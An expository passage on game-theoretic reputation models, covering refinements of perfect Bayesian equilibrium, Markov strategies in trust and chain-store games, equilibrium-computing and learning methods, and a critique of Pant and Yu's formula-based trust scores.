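| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | allowed | allowed |
| Bonanno | allowed | forbidden |
| Watson's plain consistency | forbidden | allowed |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | forbidden | forbidden |
| Sequential equilibrium | forbidden | forbidden |

Every sequential equilibrium satisfies the other definitions where they apply, and each of these is stricter than the weak version. The definitions in between cannot all be ranked by strictness. Watson notes that Bonanno's version requires more agreement between players, while plain consistency requires more careful updating about separate parts of the game. In the games that Fudenberg and Tirole studied, plain consistency implies some but not all of their requirements.

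The choice among the stricter versions hardly matters for the chain-store game. Kreps and Wilson point out that if the entrants share a single p and update it by Bayes' rule whenever possible, the game's simple structure guarantees the consistency that sequential equilibrium requires. The equilibrium in their two-entrant example satisfies even this strictest definition. The definitions restrict how players combine evidence, but they do not determine which type of monopolist is more likely to fight when neither is supposed to. An analyst needs a further assumption for that, such as plausible beliefs.

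### No signalling what you don't know

Peck sums up one of these restrictions as "You can't signal what you don't know." Suppose a buyer deals with two sellers, Ann and Bob, whose types are independent. Each has a reputation of 0.6, and the buyer expects both to honour their deals. Ann cheats but Bob does not. This pair of actions has probability zero, so under the weak version the buyer may lower both reputations to 0 and refuse to deal with either again.

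Under the stricter rule, Bob's reputation can depend only on what Bob has done. Ann doesn't know Bob's type, so nothing she does can reveal it. Both types of Bob would have honoured the deal, so his reputation stays at 0.6 and he keeps his next sale. If an opportunistic Bob would have honoured the deal only half the time, honouring it would raise Bob's reputation to 0.75, whatever Ann did.

The rule holds only if the types are independent. If Ann and Bob work for the same owner, and the owner's character influences both, Ann's cheating is evidence about Bob. The analyst should then include this correlation in the prior, so that buyers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much Bob's reputation should fall.

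The principle also applies to people who provide information. In an example from Watson, a state is good or bad with equal probability. An adviser chooses a test without knowing the state, and a client sees the chosen test and its result before deciding whether to invest. Investing earns the client 1 in the good state and loses 2 in the bad one, while the adviser always wants the client to invest. The adviser's best test passes every good state and half of the bad ones. A pass means a two-thirds chance of a good state, which is just enough for the client to invest, so the client invests 75 percent of the time.

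Yet there is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the adviser chooses a perfectly accurate test and the client invests only half the time. If the adviser switched to the more lenient test, the client would treat a pass as proof of a bad state. The client would then be inferring the state from the choice of test, even though the adviser did not know the state when choosing. Plain consistency rules out this inference, so the adviser chooses the lenient test in equilibrium.

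### Can a reputation recover from zero?

Bayes' rule can never raise a reputation of zero, because it multiplies the old probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. The reputation can recover only after an action that has probability zero given the current belief, because Bayes' rule no longer applies.

In the example with b = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10, suppose the monopolist acquiesces with three stages left. Everyone concludes that it is weak and expects it to acquiesce again. If it fights the next entrant instead, Kreps and Wilson assume that the last entrant ignores this and keeps p at 0, but they note that any value below 1/2 would also support the equilibrium. Peck describes a general procedure in which observers form a new belief when an action contradicts their belief about a player, then update it by Bayes' rule until another contradiction arises.

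Sequential equilibrium also allows p to recover, provided that a strong monopolist could have acquiesced by mistake. Out of 100 monopolists, 10 are strong, and 60 of the 90 weak ones acquiesce with three stages left. Suppose a strong one acquiesces by mistake with some tiny probability, and a weak one fights by mistake at the next stage with the same probability. One in seven of those that acquiesce and then fight is strong, so p falls to 0 after the monopolist acquiesces and recovers to 1/7 after it fights.

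A reputation can recover from zero only if the recovery is too small to make fighting profitable for a weak monopolist. If p rose above 1/2, the last entrant would stay out, and a weak monopolist would gain by fighting to restore its reputation. But entrants would then expect weak monopolists to fight, so a fight would no longer be a surprise, and by Bayes' rule p would stay at 0.

If the strong monopolist is a commitment type that never acquiesces, a monopolist that has acquiesced must be weak and cannot recover its reputation. If instead everyone makes mistakes at a known positive rate, as in Schmidt's analysis of the lending experiments, a reputation never falls to 0, and a run of good conduct can rebuild it by Bayes' rule alone.

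### How much to require

The no-trade outcome returns at p = 0.3, which is a good reason to use a stronger concept than weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. An analyst who used only the weak version could conclude that reputation had no effect, when the result came from a buyer misreading an honoured deal.

Strict conditions can also be justified without imaginary mistakes. *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* (Battigalli, 1996) starts from the principle that learning about one player's strategy should not change beliefs about another's. It shows that this principle is equivalent to the consistency requirement of sequential equilibrium in games where players can always tell who has departed from the expected strategies.

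Independence is less convincing after a surprise, though. If two sellers with spotless records both cheat on the same day, a buyer might reasonably suspect collusion or a problem with the platform. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987), by Kreps and Ramey, argues that such correlation arises naturally if no action can have zero probability. Once we allow some correlation, other forms may seem just as reasonable, including some that sequential equilibrium forbids. Battigalli finds their case quite convincing and defends independence as a useful benchmark rather than a rule beliefs must always obey.

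It is also debatable whether observers should share a belief about an unexpected action. Manea reports the objection that different people have no reason to hold the same theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes they agree about everyone's strategies. *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity* (Battigalli and Catonini, 2022) models how players in a signalling game might reason about such an action. Its assumptions lead to perfect Bayesian equilibrium with differing off-path beliefs, but not to sequential equilibrium.

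In the trust game, cheating can be deterred even if buyers disagree about what it means, as long as enough of them would refuse to pay afterwards. In the earlier two-round example with p = 0.6, suppose that 60 percent of potential second buyers would take a cheat as a sign of opportunism and refuse, while the other 40 percent would call it an accident and pay. Cheating is then worth 2 + 1.8 × 0.4 = 2.72 to an opportunist, which is less than the 2.8 he gets from honouring the deal.

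Sequential equilibrium also has practical drawbacks. Finding a suitable sequence of mistakes can take a lot of work in a complicated game. Myerson and Reny (2020) explain in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* that the original definition covers only finite games. If a seller can choose any level of effort between 0 and 1, no probability distribution can give every level a positive probability. Researchers have used various forms of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for such games, but without a general theorem that an equilibrium exists. Plain consistency extends to infinite games, though Watson adds that existence still needs a separate argument.

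The conditions of Fudenberg and Tirole seem a sensible minimum for a reputation game with observed actions and independent types. They are easy to check and prevent one player's mistake from damaging another's reputation. An author should also state what observers believe after each surprise that matters, since even sequential equilibrium may not determine these beliefs.

Watson complains that applied papers often say they impose Bayes' rule "where applicable" without explaining what this means off the equilibrium path. He examined ten articles, published in five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023, on games in which one player designs or sends information for others. By his count, one did not formally define its equilibrium concept, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game. He says that one of his own articles, from 1996, did not analyse a fully specified game either.

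## When current reputation is enough to summarise the past

In the equilibria found so far for the chain-store game and the two-round trust game, players act on p and the number of rounds left. They don't need to remember when the monopolist fought or which buyers refused to pay.

A *Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends on the past only through the current belief. The strategy may also depend on the player's own type and, if the game has a last round, on the date.

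Requiring strategies to be Markov makes them much simpler to specify. Each round of the trust game ends in a refusal, an honoured deal or a cheated buyer, so by the tenth round there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible histories. A general strategy has to give an action for each of these histories, while a Markov strategy only has to give one for each value of the reputation p in that round. But players must then behave the same way after any two histories that lead to the same p at the same date.

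The definition lets players remember the whole history, so a Markov strategy must do at least as well as every alternative, including strategies that use all of that history. Vasal and colleagues show why using the whole history brings no gain. If everyone else acts only on the public belief, and the rule for updating it is fixed, a player faces an ordinary planning problem in which only that belief and her own type matter.

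### Trust without a hidden type

Suppose the trust game goes on forever, with a new buyer in each round, and everyone knows that the seller is an opportunist. Then p is always 0. Under *grim-trigger* strategies, buyers pay and the seller honours every deal as long as he has never cheated. Once he has cheated, buyers refuse to pay, and the seller would cheat any buyer who did pay.

A seller who always honours earns 1 per round, which is worth 1/(1 − β). A seller who cheats earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring is at least as good if 1/(1 − β) ≥ 2, or β ≥ 1/2. With β = 0.9, honouring is worth 10 and cheating 2. The buyers also act optimally, because a buyer gains 1 by paying a seller with a clean record and would lose 1 by paying one who has cheated, since that seller would cheat again. These strategies therefore form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with trade in every round.

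The Markov restriction rules out this equilibrium. Every history leaves p at 0, so buyers must pay with the same probability whether or not the seller has cheated. Cheating therefore raises his payoff by 1 now without lowering his later payoffs. However patient he is, he cheats and buyers refuse to pay, as in the static game.

A public record of "never cheated" or "has cheated" sustained trust. Ouyang and colleagues point out that players can coordinate using information that affects no payoff, which creates additional equilibria. They don't call this signalling, because it conveys no private information. An analyst who included the record in the state would allow grim-trigger play again, so restricting strategies to the current state excludes such play only if the analyst first decides what the state may contain. The state usually contains only variables that directly affect someone's future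 payoff, and beliefs about those variables.

A tiny doubt about the seller's type has the same effect as adding the record. Suppose buyers think there is one chance in a million that he is a commitment type who never cheats. If β is at least 1/2, there is a Markov equilibrium in which buyers pay whenever p is above 0 and the opportunist honours every deal. Cheating would reduce p to 0, and buyers would never pay again. Because p shows whether the seller has cheated, buyers no longer need a separate record.

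### Should strategies ignore the record?

One argument for making strategies depend only on current reputation is that infinitely repeated games have too many equilibria. In the trust game with known payoffs, refusing forever is an equilibrium for any β. If β is at least 0.71, so is trading only in odd-numbered rounds. Kreps and Wilson describe this multiplicity as a plague on the theory of such games, and Vasal and colleagues defend belief-based strategies partly as a way to focus on simpler equilibria. It also seems odd to carry out a punishment that hurts both sides when the cheating has changed nobody's payoffs or information, since the seller and the next buyer would each gain by ignoring the past and returning to honest trade.

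However, real buyers do consult records, and restricting strategies to current beliefs can discard the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Vasal and colleagues prove that belief-based strategies can achieve any combination of payoffs that general strategies can, but the replacement strategies need not be an equilibrium. In the trust game, "always pay" and "always honour" ignore the record and produce the same payoffs as grim-trigger play, but the seller would deviate because nobody would punish him for cheating. Vasal and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two sets of equilibria as an open problem.

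The restriction is most useful for finding out how much a hidden type can achieve without relying on a public record. It is a poor basis for predicting that trust will fail in a market where everyone can see who has cheated.

### When p leaves something out

Kreps and Wilson say they were lucky to find an equilibrium of the chain-store game in which p summarises the past, and warn that this is not generally possible. Their example is a monopolist whose payoff a from each entrant who stays out is below 1, so deterring one entrant no longer makes up for the loss from a fight.

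With a = 0.6, b = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10, a weak monopolist never fights at stage 2, because it would lose 1 and could gain at most 0.6 from the last entrant. At stages 3 and 4 it can deter two or more entrants, so it mixes between fighting and acquiescing. A fight at either stage raises p from 1/10 to 1/2, where the last two entrants are indifferent between entering and staying out. The monopolist is willing to mix only if its expected gain from later deterrence is exactly 1, the loss from fighting.

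- **After a fight at stage 3**, only the last two entrants can provide this return. If both stay out, the monopolist earns 1.2, so the stage 2 entrant must stay out with probability at least 5/6.
- **After a fight at stage 4**, the stage 3 entrant stays out for certain, which already brings 0.6. The last two entrants must provide the other 0.4, so the stage 2 entrant can stay out with probability at most 2/3.

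The stage 2 entrant faces p = 1/2 in both cases but has to behave differently in each, so it needs to know when the fight took place. In general, Kreps and Wilson find that entrants must also consider the last j rounds, where j is the smallest whole number with ja > 1. Here j is 2. This dependence on recent rounds also complicates the end of the game for a moderately impatient monopolist.

An analyst can repair the model by adding recent play to the state. As with grim-trigger play, this information does not directly affect anyone's payoff. It matters only because indifferent entrants use it to decide how often to stay out.

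### Two reputations at once

When both sides have hidden types, the state includes a second belief. In Kreps and Wilson's two-sided game, the single entrant may also be strong, and so willing to enter even if the incumbent will fight. If r is the probability that the entrant is strong, the state is the pair (p, r), a point in the unit square.

The game becomes simple once either player reveals weakness. If the entrant stays out, r falls to 0 and the one-sided chain-store game follows. If the monopolist acquiesces, p falls to 0, and from then on the entrant always enters and the monopolist always acquiesces. Until one of these happens, each weak player chooses how long to hold out.

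Kreps and Wilson found the exact recursions for separate rounds extremely tedious, so they solved a version in continuous time. While the fight continues, a weak monopolist loses 1 per unit of time and a weak entrant loses 1 − b. If the entrant gives in with time t left, the monopolist gains at. If the monopolist gives in, the entrant gains bt. Each player is willing to mix only if the expected gain from the other giving in equals the loss from continuing. The entrant must therefore give in at the rate 1/(at), and the monopolist at the rate (1 − b)/(bt).

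With a = 2 and b = 1/2, these rates are 1/(2t) and 1/t. The monopolist gives in twice as fast, so each moment of fighting raises p by twice the percentage it raises r. If neither gives in, both beliefs must reach 1 at the same time, since each weak player would otherwise have a reason to change plans. The curve r = √p is the only path that satisfies these conditions.

Suppose p and r both start at 0.1. On the curve, r is 0.32 when p is 0.1, so the entrant's reputation is too low. Of 100 entrants, the 10 strong ones enter, along with about 22 of the 90 weak ones, which raises r to 0.32. The other 68 give in immediately. If the fight goes on, p reaches 0.2 halfway through the game. Both beliefs reach 1 when a tenth of the time is left, and by then every weak player has given in.

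A weak monopolist expects to earn about 1.37 per unit of time in this game, compared with 2 if everyone knew that the entrant was weak. The long fight requires both players to have future payoffs to protect. If the monopolist instead meets a series of entrants who are either all weak or all strong, and each plays only once, the first entrant nearly always stays out if it is weak, because it has little reason to pretend to be strong for the benefit of later entrants.

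### When a long-lived player loses nothing

In some games, a long-lived player can do as well with a Markov strategy as with any other. Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, analyse a player who may be a commitment type and faces a series of short-lived opponents. In one of their examples, a consultant works for one firm after another and chooses high or low effort. A supervisor at each firm sees a noisy public signal of the effort and decides whether to recommend a bonus. The consultant then gets a private hint about the recommendation.

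The consultant knows everything the supervisors know and more, which Dalkıran and Yüksel call a *nested* information structure. The public signal depends only on the consultant's effort, so earlier recommendations do not affect what later supervisors see. The consultant can therefore ignore the private hints without losing anything. If supervisors also update by Bayes' rule, the consultant can replace the sequence of public signals with the current belief and the date. Dalkıran and Yüksel conclude that the long-lived player's possible payoffs are the same in perfect Bayesian equilibria and in Markov ones, in both finitely and infinitely repeated games.

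The theorem also requires that the short-lived players either are never indifferent between two actions or, when indifferent, choose the action that is better for the long-lived player. The two-round trust game violates this condition, because the second buyer is indifferent at p = 1/2 and pays only 5/9 of the time when β = 0.9. It also violates the condition on signals, because a refusal hides what the seller would have done.

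Dalkıran and Yüksel caution that their equilibrium treats the long-lived player as a leader whose policy the others respond to. Under the usual definition, the others cannot see the policy, and payoffs with and without the Markov restriction can differ. In their example, a firm chooses its effort. If customers buy the expensive product, the firm earns 2 per period from high effort and 3 from slacking. If they buy the cheap product, it earns 1 from low effort. When β is at least 1/2 and everyone knows that the firm is normal, it earns 2 per period under grim-trigger play but only 1 under Markov play. The theorem therefore does not justify restricting ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibria to Markov strategies.

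### Solving for every possible belief

Ouyang et al. and Vasal et al. use the Markov structure to find equilibria when several players have private information. They divide each player's information into what everyone shares and what only that player has seen. A public belief about the players' current types summarises the shared information, and each player acts on that belief and her own current type. The types may change over time, as when a firm's costs rise or fall.

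The algorithm from Vasal and colleagues runs backward through the game and then forward.

1. Set the value of the game after the last round to zero for every belief.
2. For the last round, go through every possible belief. For each one, find a rule of behaviour for every type of every player such that none would gain by changing its own rule. Store the rules and each type's expected payoff.
3. Go back one round and do the same, but add the discounted payoff stored for the belief that each action would lead to. Bayes' rule calculates that belief from the rules themselves, so the rules must be optimal given the beliefs they produce.
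4. Continue back to the first round.
5. Start from the actual prior and look up the first round's rules. After the players act, update the belief by Bayes' rule and look up the next round's rules at the new belief.

In the last round of the trust game with β = 0.9, the players follow the same rules as in the one-shot game, and the buyer pays 5/9 of the time when p = 1/2. One more step of backward induction gives the rules for round one.

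| p before round one | First buyer | Opportunist, if paid, honours with probability | p after an honoured deal | p after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/4 | refuses | p/(1 − p) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | pays | p/(1 − p) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Above 1/2 | pays | 1 | p | 0, by assumption |

The forward pass consists only of looking up these results. If the prior is 0.3, the second row applies, and after an honoured deal the last-round rule for p = 1/2 applies. If the prior is 0.6, the third row applies, p stays at 0.6 and the second buyer pays. The same table works for any prior. Each extra round adds one such table but triples the number of histories. Vasal and colleagues prove that the procedure yields perfect Bayesian equilibria and can generate every equilibrium with this belief-based structure.

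### When the equation has no solution

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may not have one in which strategies depend only on the public belief. Step 3 can fail if a small change in behaviour causes a jump in what follows. The trust game was one example, since no first-round behaviour was consistent with the second buyer always paying at p = 1/2.

A second kind of jump comes from Bayes' rule. After an action that has probability zero, Vasal and colleagues by default keep the old belief about the player's type. At p = 0.6 this default leaves the trust game without an equilibrium, because the belief after a cheat jumps from 0.6 to 0 as soon as buyers expect any opportunist to cheat. To avoid this problem, the table uses the rule that an unexpected cheat reduces p to 0. Vasal and colleagues acknowledge that their default is one of many possible rules and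 that another would produce a different set of equilibria. Ouyang and colleagues restrict the choice less, excluding only beliefs in states that no strategies could have produced.

Vasal and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a solution to exist, but one of their examples does not meet it. When the condition fails, they suggest searching case by case. With two players, two types each and two actions, a strategy consists of four probabilities. Each is 0, 1 or something in between, which gives 3⁴ = 81 cases. Ouyang and colleagues prove existence for a subclass of games. According to Vasal and colleagues, players in that subclass act only for the present and reveal nothing about their types, which rules out reputation building.

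If the game never ends, there is no last round from which to work backward. The analyst must find the strategies and the continuation values together, from a single equation that applies in every round. Standard proofs for infinite planning problems do not establish that a solution exists, because the equation involves more than choosing the best action.

There may also be several solutions. In one of Vasal and colleagues' examples, two people each decide in two rounds whether to pay for a public good. The good is worth 1 to each of them if at least one pays. Each privately knows whether paying costs her 0.2 or 1.2, and the chance of the high cost is 10 percent. In one equilibrium, the first person never pays in round one, while the second pays if her cost is low and so reveals her type. Another equilibrium reverses their roles, and in a third, each pays about 74 percent of the time if her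 cost is low. The algorithm finds all three but gives no reason to expect one over another.

### Computing and learning equilibria in 2026

An alternative to tracking beliefs is to search the whole game tree. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays a game against itself many times. At each decision point, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and makes the actions with the largest past advantage more likely.

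The original method gives little weight to decision points that play rarely reaches, so it can leave empty threats in place. Konicki and colleagues instead calculate payoffs at every decision point as if play had reached it, using the player's beliefs there. After each round of self-play, their program updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path. Elsewhere it uses Bonanno's plausibility ranking and divides the probability equally among the most plausible histories. This equal division can ignore the prior. If two types are equally plausible after a surprise, each gets a probability of one half, even if one was far more common at the start.

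Konicki and colleagues prove that the method converges in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither the trust game nor the chain-store game is of this kind. They also tested it on about 2,000 other games, with payoffs of around 10. The most a player could gain by changing one action averaged about 0.01, and running times were of the same order as the original method's. Because the method does not impose the Markov restriction, it can in principle find equilibria that depend on a public record. But it has to process the whole game tree, which grows rapidly with each round.

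Finding an equilibrium by calculation does not show that players would learn to play it. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies learners who repeatedly adjust their strategies in whatever direction raises their payoffs. Its main theorem concerns equilibria in which every signal has a positive probability. Such an equilibrium reliably attracts nearby learners, in the sense of variational stability, if and only if it is *strict*, meaning that each player has a single best action in every situation.

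Equilibria with mixing are not strict, because a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. Sahitaj and colleagues tested four learning methods on a one-shot game modelled on Kreps and Wilson's. In the game, a sender who may be "crazy" either preys on a rival or accommodates it, and the rival then stays or leaves. In the only equilibrium, a sane sender sometimes preys to look crazy. Three of the methods, including proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method, never converged to this equilibrium in 50 runs, even when they started nearby. The fourth, optimistic mirror ascent, adds a step that anticipates the next change in payoffs. It converged in every run, typically within 70 steps from a random start.

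Convergence was much harder in a version with four types of sender. The same three methods failed again. Optimistic mirror ascent reached the equilibrium in 82 percent of runs from random starting points. It reached it in every run that started close to the equilibrium, but the median of these runs took almost 10,000 steps, compared with about 40 in the smaller game.

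## Trust scores that follow a fixed rule

To update p by Bayes' rule, an observer has to know what each type of player would have done. Designers of trust systems often avoid this problem by writing a formula that turns observed actions directly into a score. The trust scores that Pant and Yu give to organisations work this way.

### Two scores and their formulas

In Pant and Yu's model, each firm keeps two scores for its partner, both between 0 and 1. T is the firm's current trust in the partner, and R is the lasting damage from the partner's past violations. Neither score is a reputation in the sense of p.

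In each period, both firms choose at the same time how much to contribute to the partnership. A firm compares its partner's contribution a with a baseline b, which might come from a contract or from past projects. The comparison produces a signal

s = tanh(a − b),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A contribution one unit above the baseline gives a signal of 0.76, and one three units above it gives 0.995. With Pant and Yu's typical parameter values, the scores then change as follows.

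- **After a good act** (s above 0), new T = T + 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R), and new R = 0.97 × R.
- **After a shortfall** (s below 0), new T = T + 0.30 × s × T × (1 + 0.5D), and new R = 0.97 × R + 0.60 × (−s) × (1 − R).

D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the firm depends on this partner. Pant and Yu call the factor 1 − R the "trust ceiling".

Suppose that T = 0.8, R = 0 and D = 0.5, and that the partner contributes one unit less than the baseline. T falls by 0.30 × 0.76 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.23, to 0.57, and R rises to 0.46. In the next period the partner contributes one unit more than the baseline. T rises by only 0.10 × 0.76 × 0.43 × 0.54 = 0.018, to 0.59, and R falls to 0.44. The gain in T is about a thirteenth of the earlier loss.

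The three-to-one ratio between the rates 0.30 and 0.10 is therefore a poor guide to how fast trust moves. The rate for good acts applies to the distance to full trust, while the rate for shortfalls applies to existing trust. If R and D are both 0, the two effects are equal at T = 0.25, and below that level a good act raises trust by more than an equal shortfall lowers it.

The damage from one betrayal is also limited, because the signal never goes below −1. With D = 0.5, the worst possible shortfall removes only 37.5 percent of current trust. In the two-round trust game with p below 1/2, by contrast, cheating a single buyer reduces p to 0.

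### Adding tomorrow's trust to today's choice

The scores also affect payoffs. Take two firms, and write T₁₂ for firm 1's trust in firm 2. Firm 1's profit is its endowment minus its contribution a₁, plus a₁ to the power 0.75, plus a share α₁ of the joint gain γ√(a₁a₂). Its full payoff adds D₁₂ times firm 2's profit and a reciprocity term,

0.2 × T₁₂ × (a₂ − b₂) × a₁.

A firm that trusts its partner thus gains from matching a generous contribution. At T₁₂ = 0 the term disappears.

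The conditions below are a derivation from these payoffs, not equations from the paper. With all scores held fixed, firm 1's best contribution, if it lies strictly between zero and any upper limit, satisfies

0.75/a₁^0.25 + (α₁ + D₁₂α₂) × γ√(a₂/a₁)/2 + 0.2 × T₁₂ × (a₂ − b₂) = 1.

The left side is the return on contributing slightly more, and the right side is the cost. Pant and Yu state that cooperation rises with trust in equilibrium. The third term supports this only when the partner contributes more than the baseline. If the partner contributes less, a more trusting firm cuts its own contribution further.

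The third term can also become so large that no best contribution exists. At T₁₂ = 0.8, if firm 2 contributes more than 6.25 units above its baseline, every extra unit from firm 1 raises firm 1's payoff, however much it already contributes. The paper sets no upper limit on contributions, though Coopetition-Gym's *trust dilemma*, a simulation based on the model, caps them at 100.

With that cap, trust of 0.5 and a baseline of 50, the static game has one equilibrium in which both firms contribute 100 and another in which both contribute almost nothing. Because the reciprocity term can produce full cooperation in a single period, full cooperation in this model does not show that the firms care about future trust. In the static version of the buyer–seller game, by contrast, the buyer always refuses when the seller is known to be an opportunist.

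To include the future, suppose that the firms' strategies depend only on the scores, and let V₁ be firm 1's continuation value. Firm 1's contribution does not change T₁₂, its own trust in firm 2. It changes T₂₁ and R₂₁, the scores that firm 2 keeps for firm 1. If V₁ changes smoothly with those scores, the left side of the condition gains two terms:

β × (∂V₁/∂T₂₁) × (∂T₂₁/∂a₁) + β × (∂V₁/∂R₂₁) × (∂R₂₁/∂a₁),

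where T₂₁ and R₂₁ are next period's scores. The first factor in each term is the value to firm 1 of a small change in the score. The second is the effect of its contribution on that score. T₂₁ does not appear in firm 1's own payoff, so it matters to firm 1 only because it influences what firm 2 will do. If firm 2's strategy ignored the scores, both terms would be zero and the static condition would return.

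The table gives the effects on the scores per unit of extra contribution, calculated from the formulas with T₂₁ = 0.8, R₂₁ = 0 and D₂₁ = 0.5.

| Firm 1's current contribution | Effect on firm 2's trust | Effect on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the baseline | +0.02 | 0 |
| Just below the baseline | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| 3 units below the baseline | +0.003 | −0.006 |

If firm 1 benefits from being trusted, the reward for contributing a little more drops abruptly at the baseline. Over a wide range of payoffs, firm 1 does better contributing exactly the baseline than slightly more or less. A large shortfall has to be compared separately, because once a firm is three units short, falling further short loses it almost no additional trust. A firm that intends to cheat therefore has little reason to cheat moderately.

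### An equilibrium without beliefs

Pant and Yu define a "Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium with Trust" by two conditions. The first is sequential rationality, with firms anticipating how trust will evolve (β is typically 0.95). The second, "consistent trust updating", requires trust scores to follow the formulas.

The second condition takes the place of belief consistency but rules nothing out, because the formulas are part of the rules of the game and the scores follow them whatever strategies the firms choose. Belief consistency, however, can fail. In the trust game, it fails if the second buyer expects opportunists to cheat but becomes more suspicious after an honoured deal.

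*Perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium* in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) gives an example of a Bayesian condition. A defender knows which of several assets is the real one, and an attacker tries to infer it from the defender's moves. The attacker applies Bayes' rule to the defender's strategy, so the same move leads to a different inference when that strategy changes. Pant and Yu's formulas contain no strategies, so a shortfall of one unit has the same effect on the scores whether or not the players expected it.

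The firms in Pant and Yu's model have no hidden types and see all past actions and scores. The only thing a firm does not see is its partner's simultaneous choice, which it can already predict from the equilibrium strategies. Each period therefore begins a subgame, and the first condition alone defines subgame perfect equilibrium. If the strategies depend only on the current scores, the equilibrium is Markov perfect. Pant and Yu write that they focus on Markov perfect equilibrium, and they classify their model as a stochastic game, the usual name for a repeated game with a state that everyone sees. Their later companion paper, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, also explains its perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a form of subgame perfection.

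Calling the equilibrium perfect Bayesian does not lead to wrong predictions, since perfect Bayesian and subgame perfect equilibrium coincide when there is nothing to infer. But the label may lead readers to think that the firms learn about one another's character, which is not part of the model.

To make the model Bayesian, an analyst would have to add a private characteristic for each firm, such as its cost of contributing, a prior over these types, and a strategy for each type. Each firm would then hold a belief p about its partner's type and use those strategies to update it after observing the partner's behavior. The score T could remain as a separate state that affects payoffs, and it could move very differently from p. If a reliable type never fell short and an opportunist sometimes did, the shortfall in the example would reduce p to 0 but T only to 0.57.

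Pant and Yu list perfect observation as one limitation of their model and suggest that later versions let firms see only part of what their partners do. They note that Nissan's executives may have misread Renault's intentions during the crisis in the two carmakers' alliance. A model of that misreading would need to include each firm's beliefs about its partner's intentions.

### Why use a formula?

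Pant and Yu chose their approach for practical reasons. They write for requirements engineers, who work out what an organisation needs from a new system, often by interviewing groups with conflicting interests. These engineers can estimate a trust score from interviews and records, but nobody could elicit a full set of type-dependent strategies that way. Pant and Yu suggest starting trust at 0.7 to 0.9 after a successful partnership, about 0.5 for strangers, and 0.2 to 0.4 after past violations. They also object that repeated-game theory usually leaves trust implicit in the discount factor, and that models of beliefs about other people's beliefs are hard to fill in from real cases.

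Pant and Yu's other reason is that experiments and surveys suggest trust is easier to destroy than to build. Standard Bayesian trust models don't capture this, they say, because good and bad evidence have equal and opposite effects in those models.

Bayes' rule can also move a belief further after bad news than after good news, so that objection does not hold in general. In Cabral's example, good sellers' products work 90 percent of the time and bad sellers' products work 60 percent of the time. If the probability p that a seller is good starts at 0.8, a working product raises it to 0.86 and a faulty one lowers it to 0.5, a change about five times as large. An observed asymmetry is therefore not by itself evidence against Bayesian updating. People might still react to bad news more strongly than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a fixed formula can capture this.

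### What the simulations tested

Pant and Yu tested their formulas with 78,125 parameter combinations, using five values for each of seven parameters. They ran each combination through standard scenarios, such as a severe violation followed by steady cooperation.

The strength of reciprocity, one of the seven parameters and set to 0.2 above, enters the payoffs but has no direct effect on the scores. Its reported correlation with every outcome in the sensitivity table is 0.000. If the simulated firms had chosen their contributions to maximise payoffs, this parameter should have affected their behaviour and therefore trust. The scenarios probably dictated the actions. If so, the tests show how the scores respond to given behaviour, but not that the equilibrium exists or that anyone would play it.

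One of Pant and Yu's main results is a median "negativity ratio" of 3.0, which they say emerges robustly and matches behavioural research. The ratio is the erosion rate divided by the building rate, and they chose both rates. They used building rates of 0.05, 0.075, 0.10, 0.125 and 0.15, and erosion rates exactly three times as large. Dividing every erosion rate by every building rate must therefore give a median of 3, with or without a simulation. The two rates were equal in 4 percent of the combinations.

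Pant and Yu's recovery result conflicts with their interpretation. They divide trust after 35 periods of renewed cooperation by trust before the violation, and say a ratio above 1 would mean complete recovery. The median ratio was 1.11, and more than three quarters of the combinations had ratios above 1. Yet they present this as evidence of incomplete recovery, and elsewhere report a maximum recovery of 54 percent after severe violations.

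*Trust Dynamics*, the online documentation for the accompanying software, explains that trust recovers to 111 percent of its old level but would have risen about 9 percentage points higher without the violation. The documentation calls this damage permanent. The equations imply a delay instead, because R shrinks by 3 percent in every period without a new violation and so approaches 0.

### A ceiling that trust can pass

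The "ceiling" 1 − R multiplies the speed of recovery in the October 2025 equation, so it does not cap trust there either. Trust keeps rising as long as 1 − R is positive. In the example above, trust after the shortfall was 0.57, already above the ceiling of 0.54, and the next good act raised it to 0.59. If the partner keeps contributing one unit above the baseline, trust returns to 0.8 after 16 good acts and reaches 0.94 after 35.

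*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* attributes a different equation to the same trust paper. This equation replaces (1 − T) × (1 − R) with the distance from T to the ceiling, or with zero if T is above the ceiling. The online documentation also uses the distance to the ceiling but doesn't set it to zero when trust is above the ceiling, so a good act then slightly lowers trust. The simulation in Coopetition-Gym caps trust at the ceiling. The table applies all four versions to the same example, in which trust is 0.572 after the shortfall.

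| Version | Trust after one good act | Good acts needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 paper | 0.589 | 16 |
| Companion paper | 0.572 | 42 |
| Online documentation | 0.569 | 42 |
| Coopetition-Gym | 0.543 | about 28 |

In the last three versions, the ceiling holds trust down for a time but rises as the damage fades, so full recovery remains possible in the long run. The choice of version matters for an equilibrium analysis because the prospect of 42 periods of reduced trust deters a firm from a violation far more than the prospect of 16. Anyone who applies the model should therefore say which equation they used.

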